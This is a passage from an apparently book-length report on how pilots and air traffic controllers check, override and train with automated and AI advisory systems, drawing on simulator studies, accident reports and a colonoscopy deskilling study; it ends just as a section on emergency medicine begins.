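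A transparent display also shows the automation's goal, the reasoning behind it, and what the automation predicts will happen. Reviews of experiments have found that such displays can improve situation awareness and recovery from automation failures. But in many of these experiments, the automation gave poor advice because it lacked information that the operator had, such as a change in orders or the weather. Seeing the automation's reasoning makes that kind of mistake easier to catch. It would help less with a false sensor reading, which could make the displayed reasoning look sound.

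A simpler aid can also check a more advanced one. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) tested this in simulated air traffic control by highlighting aircraft that might come into conflict. The results suggest that the highlighting helps when the more advanced aid fails, provided the highlighting stays reliable. When it failed too, participants were worse at noticing the advanced aid's failure, apparently because they relied on the highlighting to show them where to look. Designers who add a second aid therefore need to ensure that one fault cannot disable both, for example by giving each its own data source.

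## Operating procedures and checklists

A second pilot or controller can notice what the first one missed, but only if checking is part of their job. Airlines and air traffic control organisations assign this checking through standard operating procedures, which are written rules for who does what, in what order, and what they say aloud. Procedures also save time in an emergency because specialists on the ground have already settled many questions the crew would otherwise have to work out in the air.

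### How two pilots check each other

In an airliner, the pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, usually through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring talks to controllers, reads the checklists and watches what the pilot flying does. They usually swap roles from one flight to the next, but the captain is in command either way.

Suppose a controller tells a crew to turn to a heading of 240 degrees. The pilot monitoring reads the instruction back over the radio, the pilot flying sets the heading and says it aloud, and the pilot monitoring checks the display. If the pilot flying has set 340 by mistake, the controller has no reason to suspect it, because the readback was correct. The pilot monitoring is the only person likely to catch the error before the aircraft turns the wrong way.

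Degani and Wiener explain in *Cockpit Checklists* that the most common method of using a checklist has two kinds of redundancy. The pilots first set up the aircraft from memory and then read the list to verify what they did, and each pilot also watches the other while they do this.

In a hypothetical example, a pilot working from memory forgets 1 item in 100. If the checklist catches nine in ten of these omissions and the other pilot catches nine in ten of the rest, only 1 item in 10,000 is still missed. But if one pilot answers without looking at the controls and the other never looks up from the card, the rate goes back to 1 in 100, even though the crew has read every item aloud.

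### From paper cards to checklists that sense

In the late 1980s, US airlines had three major accidents within 25 months in which investigators named misuse of a checklist as a probable cause. Degani and Wiener found almost no research on how to design checklists. They observed 42 crews at one airline on 72 flights without telling the crews what was being studied, interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines, and searched accident and incident records. Their study is mainly evidence of how checklists fail, because they did not try to measure how often errors occur.

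At night, some pilots took out the checklist card but did not turn on a light to read it. Others touched the card and recited the items from memory. Some called out several items together and got the answers together. On Delta flight 1141, which crashed after take-off from Dallas-Fort Worth in 1988, the expected answer about the flaps came less than a second after the question, but the crew had not extended them. Many of the pilots interviewed said they had at some time looked at a wrongly set control and seen it as correct.

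Paper checklists also have no way to mark an item that the crew has put off. One crew skipped the fuel check because the fuel had not yet arrived, and realised about ten minutes after take-off that nobody had refuelled the aircraft. In 1983, both engines of a Republic Airlines jet stopped at 35,000 feet. The first officer had been interrupted while running the climb checklist alone, and had apparently left the centre tank's fuel pumps off.

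Degani and Wiener recommended that pilots answer with the actual value, such as "125" for an airspeed, because it is too easy to say "set" without looking. They wanted the most critical items near the top, so that pilots are more likely to finish them before an interruption, and they wanted the last item to be the words "checklist complete". They also suggested repeating the few items that can cause an accident by themselves, but acknowledged that this conflicts with their advice to keep checklists short.

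An electronic checklist helps pilots keep their place by marking completed items and keeping skipped ones visible until someone deals with them. A sensing checklist also reads switch positions and ticks off items itself, so a pilot cannot check off a switch as on when it is off. However, this gives pilots less reason to check the switches themselves.

In a small NASA simulation in 1992, Kathleen Mosier, Everett Palmer and Asaf Degani gave crews a fire warning for one engine when the other was more badly damaged. Three-quarters of the crews using an electronic checklist that sensed the aircraft's state shut down the engine named in the warning, compared with a quarter of those using paper. The crews with the sensing checklist also discussed less information before they acted. The exact size of the difference is uncertain because there were so few crews, but the result fits the other experiments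 on automation bias.

Boeing shortened the checklist for its 757 by leaving out items that the aircraft's alerting system already monitors. Some airlines put them back. They had reason to be cautious, because Delta 1141 and Northwest 255 both took off without flaps after the automatic warning for that mistake failed. A shorter checklist is easier to complete properly, but it removes a backup for a warning that can fail.

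### Fifty minutes of messages on Qantas flight 32

On 4 November 2010, a turbine disc burst in one engine of a Qantas Airbus A380 about four minutes after take-off from Singapore. Fragments damaged about 650 wires, along with parts of the fuel, hydraulic, electrical and braking systems. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), describes how the crew handled the many messages that resulted.

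The aircraft's monitoring system detects faults and shows the crew the steps for dealing with each one. The system first showed an engine overheat warning, which required the crew to reduce the engine to idle and wait 30 seconds. During the wait, a fire warning appeared for a second or two. The overheat warning returned and the 30 seconds started again. The crew shut down the engine and tried to discharge both of its fire extinguisher bottles, but never got confirmation that either had worked.

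The aircraft was still controllable and had plenty of fuel, so the crew circled near the airport while they worked through the messages. They told air traffic control this would take about 30 minutes, but it took about 50. During this time they did not answer the cabin crew's calls about damage to the wing, and they acknowledged a message from the airline but did not have time to reply.

The procedures dealt with faults one at a time, so the crew had to judge whether each step made sense for the aircraft as a whole. When fuel system messages appeared, they decided not to transfer more fuel because they did not know whether the system was intact. The second officer went into the cabin to look and saw fuel leaking from the left wing. This evidence was valuable because it did not depend on the damaged wiring.

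The crew then had trouble calculating the landing distance because so many systems had failed, but eventually worked out that the runway was long enough. The aircraft stopped about 150 metres from the end, and nobody on board reported an injury. The ATSB found that the crew had worked as a competent team and followed standard procedures.

They also had unusual advantages. Five pilots were in the cockpit, because two check captains were aboard for a training exercise, and the aircraft stayed controllable long enough for them to finish the list. A crew of two with ten minutes left would have needed a rule for when to abandon the list. An assistant could help in such a case by grouping messages with the same cause and putting urgent steps first, although on flight 32 it would have had to rely on data from damaged systems.

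### What a procedure for advice has to settle

A procedure for using AI advice needs to give operators more choices than accepting or rejecting it. Gaube and colleagues list six responses to a recommendation in their template for air traffic control. The table applies them to a cockpit assistant that recommends an airport after a failure.

| Response | What the crew does | What the crew needs |
|---|---|---|
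| Accept | Diverts to the recommended airport | Confidence that the inputs are right |
| Override | Chooses another airport | An alternative they have checked |
| Modify | Corrects an input and recalculates | Access to the inputs |
| Verify | Asks a controller or the airline about weather and runways | Time, and a separate source |
| Disable | Turns off the recommendations and plans by hand | Recent practice at doing so |
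| Escalate | Reports the problem to technical staff | Usually nothing until after landing |

The template omits how long each response takes. A controller can override a recommendation in seconds, but asking a supervisor or pilot to verify it may take longer than the time left to resolve the conflict. The procedure therefore has to specify which responses are realistic at each point in the time budget.

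The procedure also has to say whether the advice is an order or an input. A resolution advisory is an order in all but exceptional cases, because the pilot has no time to check it. Most other advice should be an input, and the procedure should state that operators may decline it without having to justify the decision at the time. If managers question only the people who decline, staff will soon learn that accepting is easier.

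A recommendation that appears on both pilots' screens at once can mislead both of them, as happened with the pairs of students in Skitka's experiment. One remedy is to show it first to the pilot monitoring and have the pilot flying name a preferred option before seeing it. This takes time, but only one pilot has to do it, and the crew keeps one independent opinion. If the pilots later disagree and one of them sides with the system after seeing its answer, that pilot and the system should not count as two votes against one.

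Like the checklist answer "set", the instruction "verify the recommendation" is too vague. A better instruction names the item and the source, for example "compare the runway length with the airport chart". The source must also be independent. If the assistant and the pilots' tablet get their weather from the same service, comparing them will show only that both received the same data.

Some disagreements will remain when time runs out, so the procedure needs a default. A good default is the action that would do the least harm if wrong. For a controller, this would usually be a fail-safe instruction. The captain or responsible controller still decides, but a default prevents the crew from losing time arguing.

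Operators also need to know when to switch the assistant off. The triggers should be easy to recognise, such as a lost data source or two contradictory recommendations within a minute. Crews may not follow even a clear rule, as happened on Air France 447, so it is safer if the system also withdraws its advice when it loses essential data. In a control room, the supervisor may then have to reduce traffic to what people can handle without the tool.

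Finally, someone has to learn from how the recommendations turn out. Gaube and colleagues propose recording which recommendations controllers accept or reject, along with intermediate calculations such as wind estimates, so that specialists can find out why a prediction was wrong. The log should also include which recommendations turned out to be right. A tool that is right 95% of the time makes about 10 errors in 200 recommendations, give or take 3. If its accuracy falls to 90%, it makes about 20. An analyst with every controller's records would probably notice the change, though an individual controller might not.

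### A diversion recommendation, step by step

In a simulator study for EASA, nine crews dealt with the loss of two hydraulic systems on an Airbus A350 over the Atlantic, between Scotland and Iceland (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025, *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*). The aircraft needed about 2,500 to 3,800 metres to land, depending on the runway's condition and the crew's choice of braking and thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards to slow the aircraft.

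Three crews calculated the landing distance without reversers, which the failure had not affected. They got more than 3,400 metres, which ruled out every airport they were considering except London, about an hour further away. The aircraft's display was showing a red instruction to land as soon as possible. Rutten and colleagues could not establish whether these crews had forgotten the reversers or had deliberately left them out of the calculation as an extra margin.

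The crews had no AI adviser, but several pilots said they would like one to suggest airports. Suppose they had one, and it recommended London because it had also left out the reversers. The distances below are invented.

Before the crew considers the recommendation, one pilot should make sure the autopilot is still flying the aircraft while the other completes the urgent steps for the failure. They can then use FORDEC, a decision method that airlines teach. The letters stand for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check. The facts are that two hydraulic systems have failed and the reversers still work. The pilot flying names Keflavik in Iceland and Prestwick in Scotland as options before looking at the adviser's answer.

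The pilot monitoring then opens the recommendation and reads out its main inputs: London, 3,500 metres required, reversers not used. From the last item, the crew can see in a few seconds why they disagree with the adviser.

The pilots now verify the calculation. The pilot monitoring enters the failure again from the aircraft's status page, includes the reversers and gets 2,700 metres. Keflavik has 3,000 metres available, so the margin is 300 metres. The pilot flying asks a controller for the current wind, runway condition and any closures, instead of relying on the weather the adviser used.

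If the crew corrects the reverser setting in the adviser, it may then recommend Keflavik too. They should not treat this as independent confirmation, because their own correction changed the recommendation. The new recommendation is useful mainly as a check on whether they have overlooked something else, such as a closed runway.

London's longer runway would leave room for failed reversers or a wet surface, while Keflavik avoids another hour of flying with damaged hydraulics. If the controller reports a dry runway and a steady headwind at Keflavik, the captain would have good reason to override the adviser's recommendation of London. If that runway is icy, the 300-metre margin may be too small, and the captain could accept London for a better reason than the adviser gave.

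The crew also cannot spend long discussing which airport to choose. At 480 knots, the aircraft covers 120 nautical miles in 15 minutes. That puts an airport straight ahead 15 minutes closer and one directly behind 15 minutes further away, changing the difference in flying time by half an hour. A procedure might therefore require a decision within five minutes, unless a fire or loss of control requires one sooner. After turning towards Keflavik, the crew checks the weather again and, after landing, reports that the adviser left out the working thrust reversers.

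Better engineering could prevent much of this error. In the simulator, crews had to enter the failure into the landing calculator by hand because the calculator had no link to the aircraft's sensors. Rutten and colleagues recommend such a link, which some airlines already have. The link would remove a source of typing errors, but a wrong sensor reading would then affect the failure message, the calculation and the adviser at once.

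### Tests of cockpit and tower assistants

*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) describes one of several prototype assistants built by HAIKU, a European research project. When a sudden event startles a pilot who is flying alone, the assistant directs them to the instruments that matter, while the pilot stays in charge. Good directions could save time, but the pilot would get any wrong ones when least able to question them.

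A second HAIKU assistant helps crews choose another airport when bad weather or a closure keeps them from landing at their destination. It considers runway length and fuel but also passengers' connections. The crew can discuss the options with it before making the final choice. An assistant like this should probably show safety and convenience separately, because a single ranking could hide that an airport came first mainly for its connections.

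HAIKU's third assistant is for remote towers, where controllers manage an airport from somewhere else. It carries out repetitive tasks and can take some actions unless the controller vetoes them, which is level 6 on the ten-level scale of automation. The controller steps in when something unusual happens, such as an aircraft failing to leave the runway. The assistant reduces routine work but leaves the controller with the monitoring and late takeover that Bainbridge warned about.

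Licensed pilots and controllers have tried such prototypes in simulations. The researchers also used the prototypes to test a list of 165 design requirements, and found that the design teams accepted this approach. These findings concern how to design assistants and don't show whether the assistants reduce errors or save time.

SafeTeam, another European project, developed a machine-learning tool that warns airline pilots when an approach is likely to become unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast. The tool gave a text warning but did not suggest a correction. The SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025) reports that pilots in focus groups doubted they needed it, because they usually recognise such approaches and know what to do.

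The value of an AI warning about an unstable approach depends largely on how early it comes. Many airlines require an approach to be stable by 1,000 feet above the ground, about 3 miles from the runway. At 140 knots, a warning 10 miles out gives the crew about three minutes to slow down or extend the flaps before that point. A warning at 4 miles gives them about 26 seconds, and by then they can probably see the problem themselves.

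SafeTeam's assistant for en-route controllers forecasts how complex the traffic will become. The British regulator reviewed the tool and found that it had no way to detect a gradual loss of accuracy and did not seem to show how uncertain its forecasts were. The tool was still in development at the time, so the developers could still fix both problems. The SafeTeam Consortium concluded that it was too early for regulators to take a position on the project's assistants.

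Researchers have also tried using language models to tailor advice. In *Leveraging Large Language Models as an Interface to Conflict Resolution*, Berro, Deligiannaki and colleagues (2025) have a language model remove or rank solutions that a conventional program has already found, following rules that controllers write in plain words. In tests on artificial data, the model succeeded in most cases but made errors that the researchers consider important for future designs. Newer models may well make fewer. The design is sensible because the model chooses among calculated solutions instead of inventing headings, but it can still remove the best one or rank it too low.

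A language model could search an aircraft's manuals and display the approved checklist that best fits the fault, and the crew could check the title and conditions before using it. It could also combine several checklists into a new one, but this is riskier because a step that is safe for one fault may be dangerous when another system has failed, as the Qantas crew feared with the fuel transfer. Any assistant that adapts a checklist should at least mark its changes and keep the approved version readily available.

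### Replacing the second pilot or controller

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps, so that long flights would need fewer pilots. In a two-pilot crew, one pilot may already nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, and a 20-minute recovery period follows. Under the proposal, which EASA calls extended minimum crew operations, one pilot would be alone for two hours or more while the other rested outside the cockpit.

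The A350 study tested this arrangement in 18 simulated flights. In each, a first officer was flying alone when a passenger fell ill or the hydraulics failed. After the first hydraulic failure, these pilots rated their mental workload at a median of 7.9 out of 10, and two gave it the maximum. One accidentally disconnected the autopilot and noticed only because an alarm went off.

In eight of the 18 flights, the first officer chose a diversion before the captain was back on duty. Crews later corrected four of these choices. One first officer had picked Lisbon, where a closed runway direction would have meant landing with a strong tailwind, and realised the mistake while explaining the decision to the captain. The captain's presence helped the first officer find the error, but an assistant that simply displays a second opinion might not have the same effect.

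The captains were supposed to wait 15 minutes before helping, to allow for sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. In the hydraulic failure scenario, six of the nine did not wait. Pilots called the rule artificial, and captains will probably not follow a procedure in a real emergency if most of them break it in a simulator. The captains had not slept, so the study provides little evidence about how well a groggy pilot would perform. It also had no flights with both pilots in the cockpit throughout, so it is unclear how many of the mistakes a full crew would have prevented.

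The project's last assessment, *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), looked at what might replace the missing pilot. The table draws on this report.

| What a second pilot does | Possible substitute | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Checks settings and actions | Automatic cross-checks | Works only for predictable tasks |
| Notices illness or drowsiness | Sensors, or visits by cabin crew | Sensors miss subtle cases; visits may come too late |
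| Questions a decision | The pilot's own check, or an adviser | A separate view of the situation |
| Takes over | The autopilot, then the resting pilot | Full alertness, for up to 35 minutes after waking |

An AI assistant can be better than a pilot at routine checks and still leave more errors uncorrected. Suppose a pilot makes 1,000 errors, of which 900 are wrong settings and 100 are poor judgements. A second pilot who catches 90% of each kind leaves 100 errors, including 10 poor judgements. An AI assistant that catches 99% of the wrong settings but none of the poor judgements leaves 109, including all 100 poor judgements. These numbers are invented, but they show why a high detection rate for one kind of error is not enough to justify replacing a person.

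Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently show that the proposal is as safe as flying with two pilots. This does not prove that it is less safe, and the manufacturers had not given them details of all the systems they planned to use. But the burden of proof is on those who want to remove a safeguard. *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025), a medical journal article that a pilots' union reprinted, raises the same concern about sensors meant to detect an incapacitated pilot. The union has an interest in keeping two pilots, but the researchers working for EASA reached the same view on this point.

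Researchers are exploring a similar change in air traffic control, where two controllers traditionally share a sector. One talks to the aircraft while the other plans ahead and coordinates with neighbouring sectors. Berro and colleagues designed their language-model tool for single-controller operations, after controllers in workshops identified conflict resolution as an important task to support. Such a tool could take over some of the planning, but it would not detect that a pilot had read back the wrong height. If it failed, the controller would suddenly have to do both jobs, and a supervisor would need time to find a colleague or split the sector.

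EASA has decided to focus on developing new cockpit technology for two-pilot crews, and says that any later reduction in crew will depend on evidence from normal two-pilot flights. This is a good order because airlines can count the errors an assistant catches while a second pilot is still there to deal with those it misses. They will have to record the errors caught by the assistant and by the second pilot separately, because a pilot who knows that a machine is checking may check less, which would make the assistant look more useful than it is.

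## Training and the loss of skill

Procedures can require operators to check an AI system's advice, override it or switch the system off, but operators also need the skill to do so. Advisory systems make that skill harder to build and keep. Operators lose everyday practice when tasks are automated, as Bainbridge warned, and a good advisory system makes mistakes so rarely that they have few chances to learn to recognise them.

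### What operators need to learn

Operators need to know what their system cannot detect. TCAS II cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off, and a conflict alert may not account for an instruction that the controller gave only by radio. With a learned system, operators also need to know which conditions the training data left out. A rerouting tool trained mainly on summer thunderstorms may give poor advice in a snowstorm.

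Operators also need to know the system's typical errors. UK controllers learned these from experience and from colleagues on their watch. A one-day course could teach many of these errors if someone had collected them, but instructors would have to revise it whenever the software changed.

A quick check is worth teaching only if operators can do it in the time available. With a cockpit assistant that recommends airports, for example, pilots could read out the inputs to the landing calculation. Pilots have no time to check a resolution advisory, so their training should concentrate on starting the manoeuvre within 5 seconds. All operators must be able to keep working without the system, even if they can then handle less traffic.

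Operators learn little about rare errors from everyday work. Suppose a tool gives one wrong recommendation in 10,000 and a controller sees 50 recommendations in a shift. The controller will meet an error about once in 200 shifts, or roughly once a year, and may not notice it. Meanwhile, thousands of correct recommendations will lead the controller to trust the tool. Operators will get little practice at catching its errors unless trainers introduce some deliberately.

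### Warning people or letting them experience a failure

Telling operators that the system can be wrong is the easiest way to prepare them, but it does not seem to be enough. The students in Skitka's experiment knew that their aid made mistakes and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

In an experiment published in 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 participants supervise a simulated life-support system with a computer aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. They told everyone that the aid could fail, but half of the participants also received wrong diagnoses from it during training. This half later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than the others, although the training did not eliminate complacency.

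In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey report that these participants did not watch the system any more closely while the aid was silent. The researchers therefore ran a companion experiment in which the aid sometimes failed to report a fault. Engineering students were warned that the aid might fail, then practised on ten faults. For half of the students, the aid missed two of the ten. In the test that followed, it missed two faults and then gave a wrong diagnosis. The table shows the results for the 23 students who followed the instructions.

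| What the students did in the test | Warned only | Warned and exposed to missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three in four | About three in four |

Exposure to missed faults made the students much better at catching the first one, but no better at catching a wrong diagnosis. Similarly, an operator who has seen a tool miss a conflict may not have learned to question the headings it recommends. Trainers therefore need to simulate a failure of each function that operators rely on.

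The warned group caught up after a single real failure, which suggests that people can learn a lot from one example. In a cockpit or control room, though, that first failure could be an accident.

A larger experiment found that exposure to wrong diagnoses can also stop people following bad advice. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had 88 students work with a similar aid. Of those who had not yet seen it fail, 20% followed a wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 5% of those who had received a wrong diagnosis at the start. In the groups that worked with the aid longest, students who had seen the early failure looked at 97% of the readings needed to check each diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others. The more thorough students did not take measurably longer, which is encouraging for operators with little time.

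Looking at the right readings did not always help students spot a wrong diagnosis. Of the eleven who followed it, five had looked at every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Most of those five seem not to have properly taken the readings in. Training should therefore ask operators to say what a reading means, not only to look at it.

The 20% and 5% represent only nine and two people. The participants were students, they experienced the failures within hours of the test, and their aid failed far more often than a certified system should. It is unclear whether one simulated failure would still influence an experienced controller six months later. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, trust had only partly recovered after the fifteen correct diagnoses that followed an early failure, but a working controller might see thousands of correct outputs.

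Exposure to planted errors could also make operators reject more good advice. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time, and training raises the share of wrong advice that operators correct from 40% to 60%. Over 10,000 recommendations, they would correct 100 more errors. But if the same training raises the share of right advice they reject from 2% to 4%, they would also reject 190 more correct recommendations. Trainers should measure both rates, and mix planted errors with plenty of correct advice that looks odd at first sight.

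### Training for surprise

Exercises work less well when people know what is coming. Airline training is often predictable, partly because regulators want standardised tests. In 2013, Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams gave airline pilots emergencies in a simulator, some presented as the pilots had rehearsed them and others without the usual cues. The pilots handled the rehearsed versions well, but their responses to the others were less consistent and often less appropriate. This fits EASA's warning that a startled or surprised pilot may drop a well-learned procedure and do the first thing that comes to mind.

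Landman (2018) tested whether less predictable practice would help. Twenty airline pilots practised handling engine and rudder failures for about half an hour in a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft, a type most of them rarely flew. Ten knew which failure was coming and flew the same version of it repeatedly. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong, and the order and timing of their failures varied, as did the wind and, for engine failures, which engine failed.

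All the pilots then faced a harder problem, in which one engine gradually lost power during take-off and the rudder later lost most of its effect. They had practised handling each failure but had never had to land with both. Nine of the ten pilots with unpredictable practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the second group lost control in the air.

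The pilots with unpredictable practice flew better after naming the failures, though they did not name them measurably faster. They flew better mainly because they understood how the engines and speed affected control. As they slowed to the critical speed near the end, they had the working engine at 19% of full throttle on average. The other group had it at 56%, which tended to roll the aircraft over.

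The pilots carried over from the training an understanding of how the aircraft behaves with uneven thrust, but they did not become better at handling surprises in general. In a separate test, the airspeed reading slowly became wrong, a fault neither group had practised handling. Both groups took about two minutes to identify it, with no reliable difference between them.

Landman's test came soon after a single short session, so it did not measure how long the benefit lasts. It also involved no advisory system. Still, the difference in landings is large enough to take seriously, and the method would be easy to apply to AI advice. An instructor could leave the error out of the briefing and vary which function fails, because operators who always practise the same error may learn to spot only that one. In one session the AI might use an old wind report, and in another it might fail to account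 for a closed runway.

Unpredictable practice can also seem less effective than it is. In Landman's experiment, the pilots who had it were slower to identify the rudder failures during practice. A training manager who compared the two courses by how pilots performed during practice could easily choose the worse one.

### Which flying skills fade

Pilots who rely on automation lose some skills more easily than others. In a 1971 study, pilots who had stopped flying for four months could still scan their instruments and handle the controls, but had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

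Airline pilots today fly often, but with the automation on. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours. The pilots flew with different amounts of automation, alongside a second pilot who carried out routine tasks but had been told not to point out problems. During the arrival phase, the pilots could still steer accurately by hand. They made far more mistakes when they had to do the mental work of navigating without the flight computer, or work out which instrument was faulty without the usual warning.

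| Task | Share of attempts with a significant error |
|---|---|
| Staying on course during arrival, by hand and without a flight director | 1 of 48 |
| Setting the final approach course from a chart | 4 of 16 |
| Identifying the point at which to abandon the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Stopping the descent at the published minimum height | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the published heading after abandoning the approach | 6 of 16 |
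| Comparing a faulty altimeter with the others | 5 of 16 did not |
| Comparing a faulty heading indicator with the others | 6 of 16 did not |

Only one pilot completed the navigation exercise without an error. When all the airspeed readings became unreliable, 15 of the 16 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning at least once, and half of them did so four times or more.

All 16 pilots said something was wrong when the altimeter lagged, but only 11 checked another altimeter. These pilots had trouble understanding the problem, the step that follows noticing it in the time budget.

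Not all these errors can be blamed on automation. Casner and colleagues had no record of how well the pilots had flown earlier in their careers, and in normal service a second pilot would have caught some of the mistakes. But the pattern matches the 1971 results, and none of the pilots ever practised navigating the older way. Every two minutes or so, the researchers also asked the pilots what they were thinking about, and those whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors. Pilots who follow what the automation is doing may keep their skills better, or less skilled pilots may find it harder to concentrate.

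Operators most easily lose the skills they need to judge advice. A pilot has to know where the aircraft is and what comes next to see that a recommended heading is wrong. Petitt (2018) argues in *Structural Redesign of Pilot Training for Aviation Safety in Automated Aircraft* that pilots' lack of understanding may be a bigger problem in recent accidents than lost flying skill. If so, more hand-flying alone would not solve the problem.

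Casner and colleagues' reassuring result about hand-flying comes from pilots who had learned to fly by hand thoroughly before they began to rely on automation. It may not apply to a new generation of pilots who get less of this early training, or to controllers who have worked with AI advice since their first day, because neither group would have an old skill to fall back on.

### The colonoscopy study

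An often-cited case of skills apparently declining after the introduction of AI comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the colon, and an AI tool can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used such a tool performed without it.

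Four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and then, according to The Hospitalist, randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without it. The researchers compared the 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after the introduction. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one growth of a kind that can become cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills*. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

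The fall is unlikely to be pure chance, but the study cannot show that AI caused it. The centres randomised the use of AI only after introducing it, so the comparison between the two periods is observational. The analysis adjusted for age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways, and the second period was during a pandemic winter.

Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have become complacent rather than lost their skill, so "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over years, and Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest that doctors who are used to AI may become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. The difference matters for training because a reminder or a change of routine might restore attention in days, while a lost skill needs practice.

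It is also unclear how much the tool helped at these centres. Particle.news' *AI Use in Colonoscopies Linked to Decline in Clinician Detection Skills* reports a detection rate of 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it in the same period, but the rate with AI was no better than the rate before the tool was introduced. One expert told the Science Media Centre that AI still found more cancers overall. The figures do not support this if the comparison is with the earlier period, and they count growths that may become cancer, not cancers.

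Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, said in a 2026 Scientific American article that more studies are needed to confirm the effect and that deskilling has no established solution yet. For now, the study is a good reason to measure unaided performance before and after introducing a tool, but it is too weak to predict how much skill controllers or pilots would lose.

### AI as a trainer

AI can also help people learn. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that machine learning could adapt training to each pilot using data from training and flights. If a trainee handles engine failures well but often misreads the wind, the program could offer more exercises with difficult winds.

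An advisory program can also help teach trainees if they decide before seeing its advice. A trainee controller could solve a conflict, see the program's solution and then watch a simulation of both. This gives quick feedback that live traffic rarely provides. The program could make learning worse if trainees see its answer before they have thought about the problem.

So far, this case is based more on reasoning than on results. A fair test would have people who trained with AI and people who trained without it do the same task with the AI switched off. With the AI on, scores would reflect both what people had learned and what the AI did for them.

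### Practising without the system

Casner and colleagues recommend more frequent practice of the mental skills, whether in flight, in regular simulator sessions or on ordinary computers. Computer practice is cheap because keeping track of a route or diagnosing a faulty instrument does not require a moving cockpit.

To maintain their cognitive skills, operators have to practise without the aids that normally do that work for them. In one study, 11 of 16 pilots at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to stay in practice but kept the flight director on, so they moved the controls themselves while the computer still showed them where to steer. Only two sometimes flew without either. Similarly, controllers who turn off an adviser's recommendations but keep its conflict markings practise resolving conflicts but not detecting them.

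Doing some of the work unaided may not be enough to maintain skill. The Polish doctors presumably kept doing some colonoscopies without AI throughout the second period, because the centres chose at random which examinations would use it, yet detection in the unaided examinations still fell. A doctor who misses a growth usually does not find out. In a simulator, an instructor can show people what they missed without putting passengers or patients at risk.

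Existing rules partly address skill loss. In the United States, pilots may go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good weather, but only six months if they want to fly on instruments. The shorter limit reflects the finding that mental skills fade faster. But these limits were a response to pilots who stop flying, and an airline pilot who flies every week with the automation on easily stays within them.

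The FAA has encouraged airline pilots to fly by hand. Petitt notes that they have few opportunities to do so and expected fewer as airspace modernisation went ahead.

In competency-based training, instructors grade abilities such as problem solving, manual flying and managing workload in varied scenarios, instead of having pilots repeat a fixed list of manoeuvres. ICAO published a manual for this kind of airline training in 2013. In Europe, air traffic control units have competence schemes for their controllers, with refresher training that covers emergencies and unusual situations. Both systems allow sessions in which the AI adviser is deliberately wrong or absent, but instructors have to add them. Varied scenarios in which the adviser is always right would still teach people to accept its advice.

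Aviation professionals surveyed by EASA (2025) were concerned that people's knowledge and abilities could decline if AI took over their tasks. They rated their acceptance of eight hypothetical uses of AI at 4.4 out of 7 on average, and about two-thirds rejected at least one. The survey measured concern rather than actual loss of skill, but the respondents know the work and probably have a good idea of which tasks keep them in practice.

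EASA's proposed rules for AI in aviation call for organisations to build up expertise and to design systems so that operators understand the systems' limits and can intervene. The rules would also stop a certified system from learning while in service, so its behaviour would change only with a controlled update. This would help trainers, because the typical errors they teach operators to expect would stay the same until the next update. It would make sense to retrain operators with each update.

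Mitchell advises flight schools to teach the different levels of AI and to concentrate for now on systems that assist a human decision-maker. He also mentions the European requirement that staff have enough "AI literacy", or general knowledge of AI. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants human operators to remain the sole decision-makers and considers AI systems unsuitable for safety-critical work if nobody can follow their reasoning.

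The pilots' position depends more on training than it may seem. A crew that can no longer navigate without the computer has little basis for questioning its recommendation, even if the rules give the crew the final decision. A general course on AI will not help much. It resembles the warning given to all the students in the Berlin study, and most of those who got only the warning overlooked the first fault that the aid missed.

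## Emergency medicine, nuclear control rooms and air defence

Most of the evidence on advice in aviation comes from simulators, recordings and accident reports. Fatal crashes are too rare for a trial that switches a warning system on for half of all flights to measure its effect on them. Hospitals and ambulance services handle thousands of life-threatening emergencies a year, so researchers there can run such trials. Nuclear regulators have long had to judge in advance whether a crew can act in time. Air defence provides a well-documented case of operators who had the power of veto but almost nothing on which to base its use.

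### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

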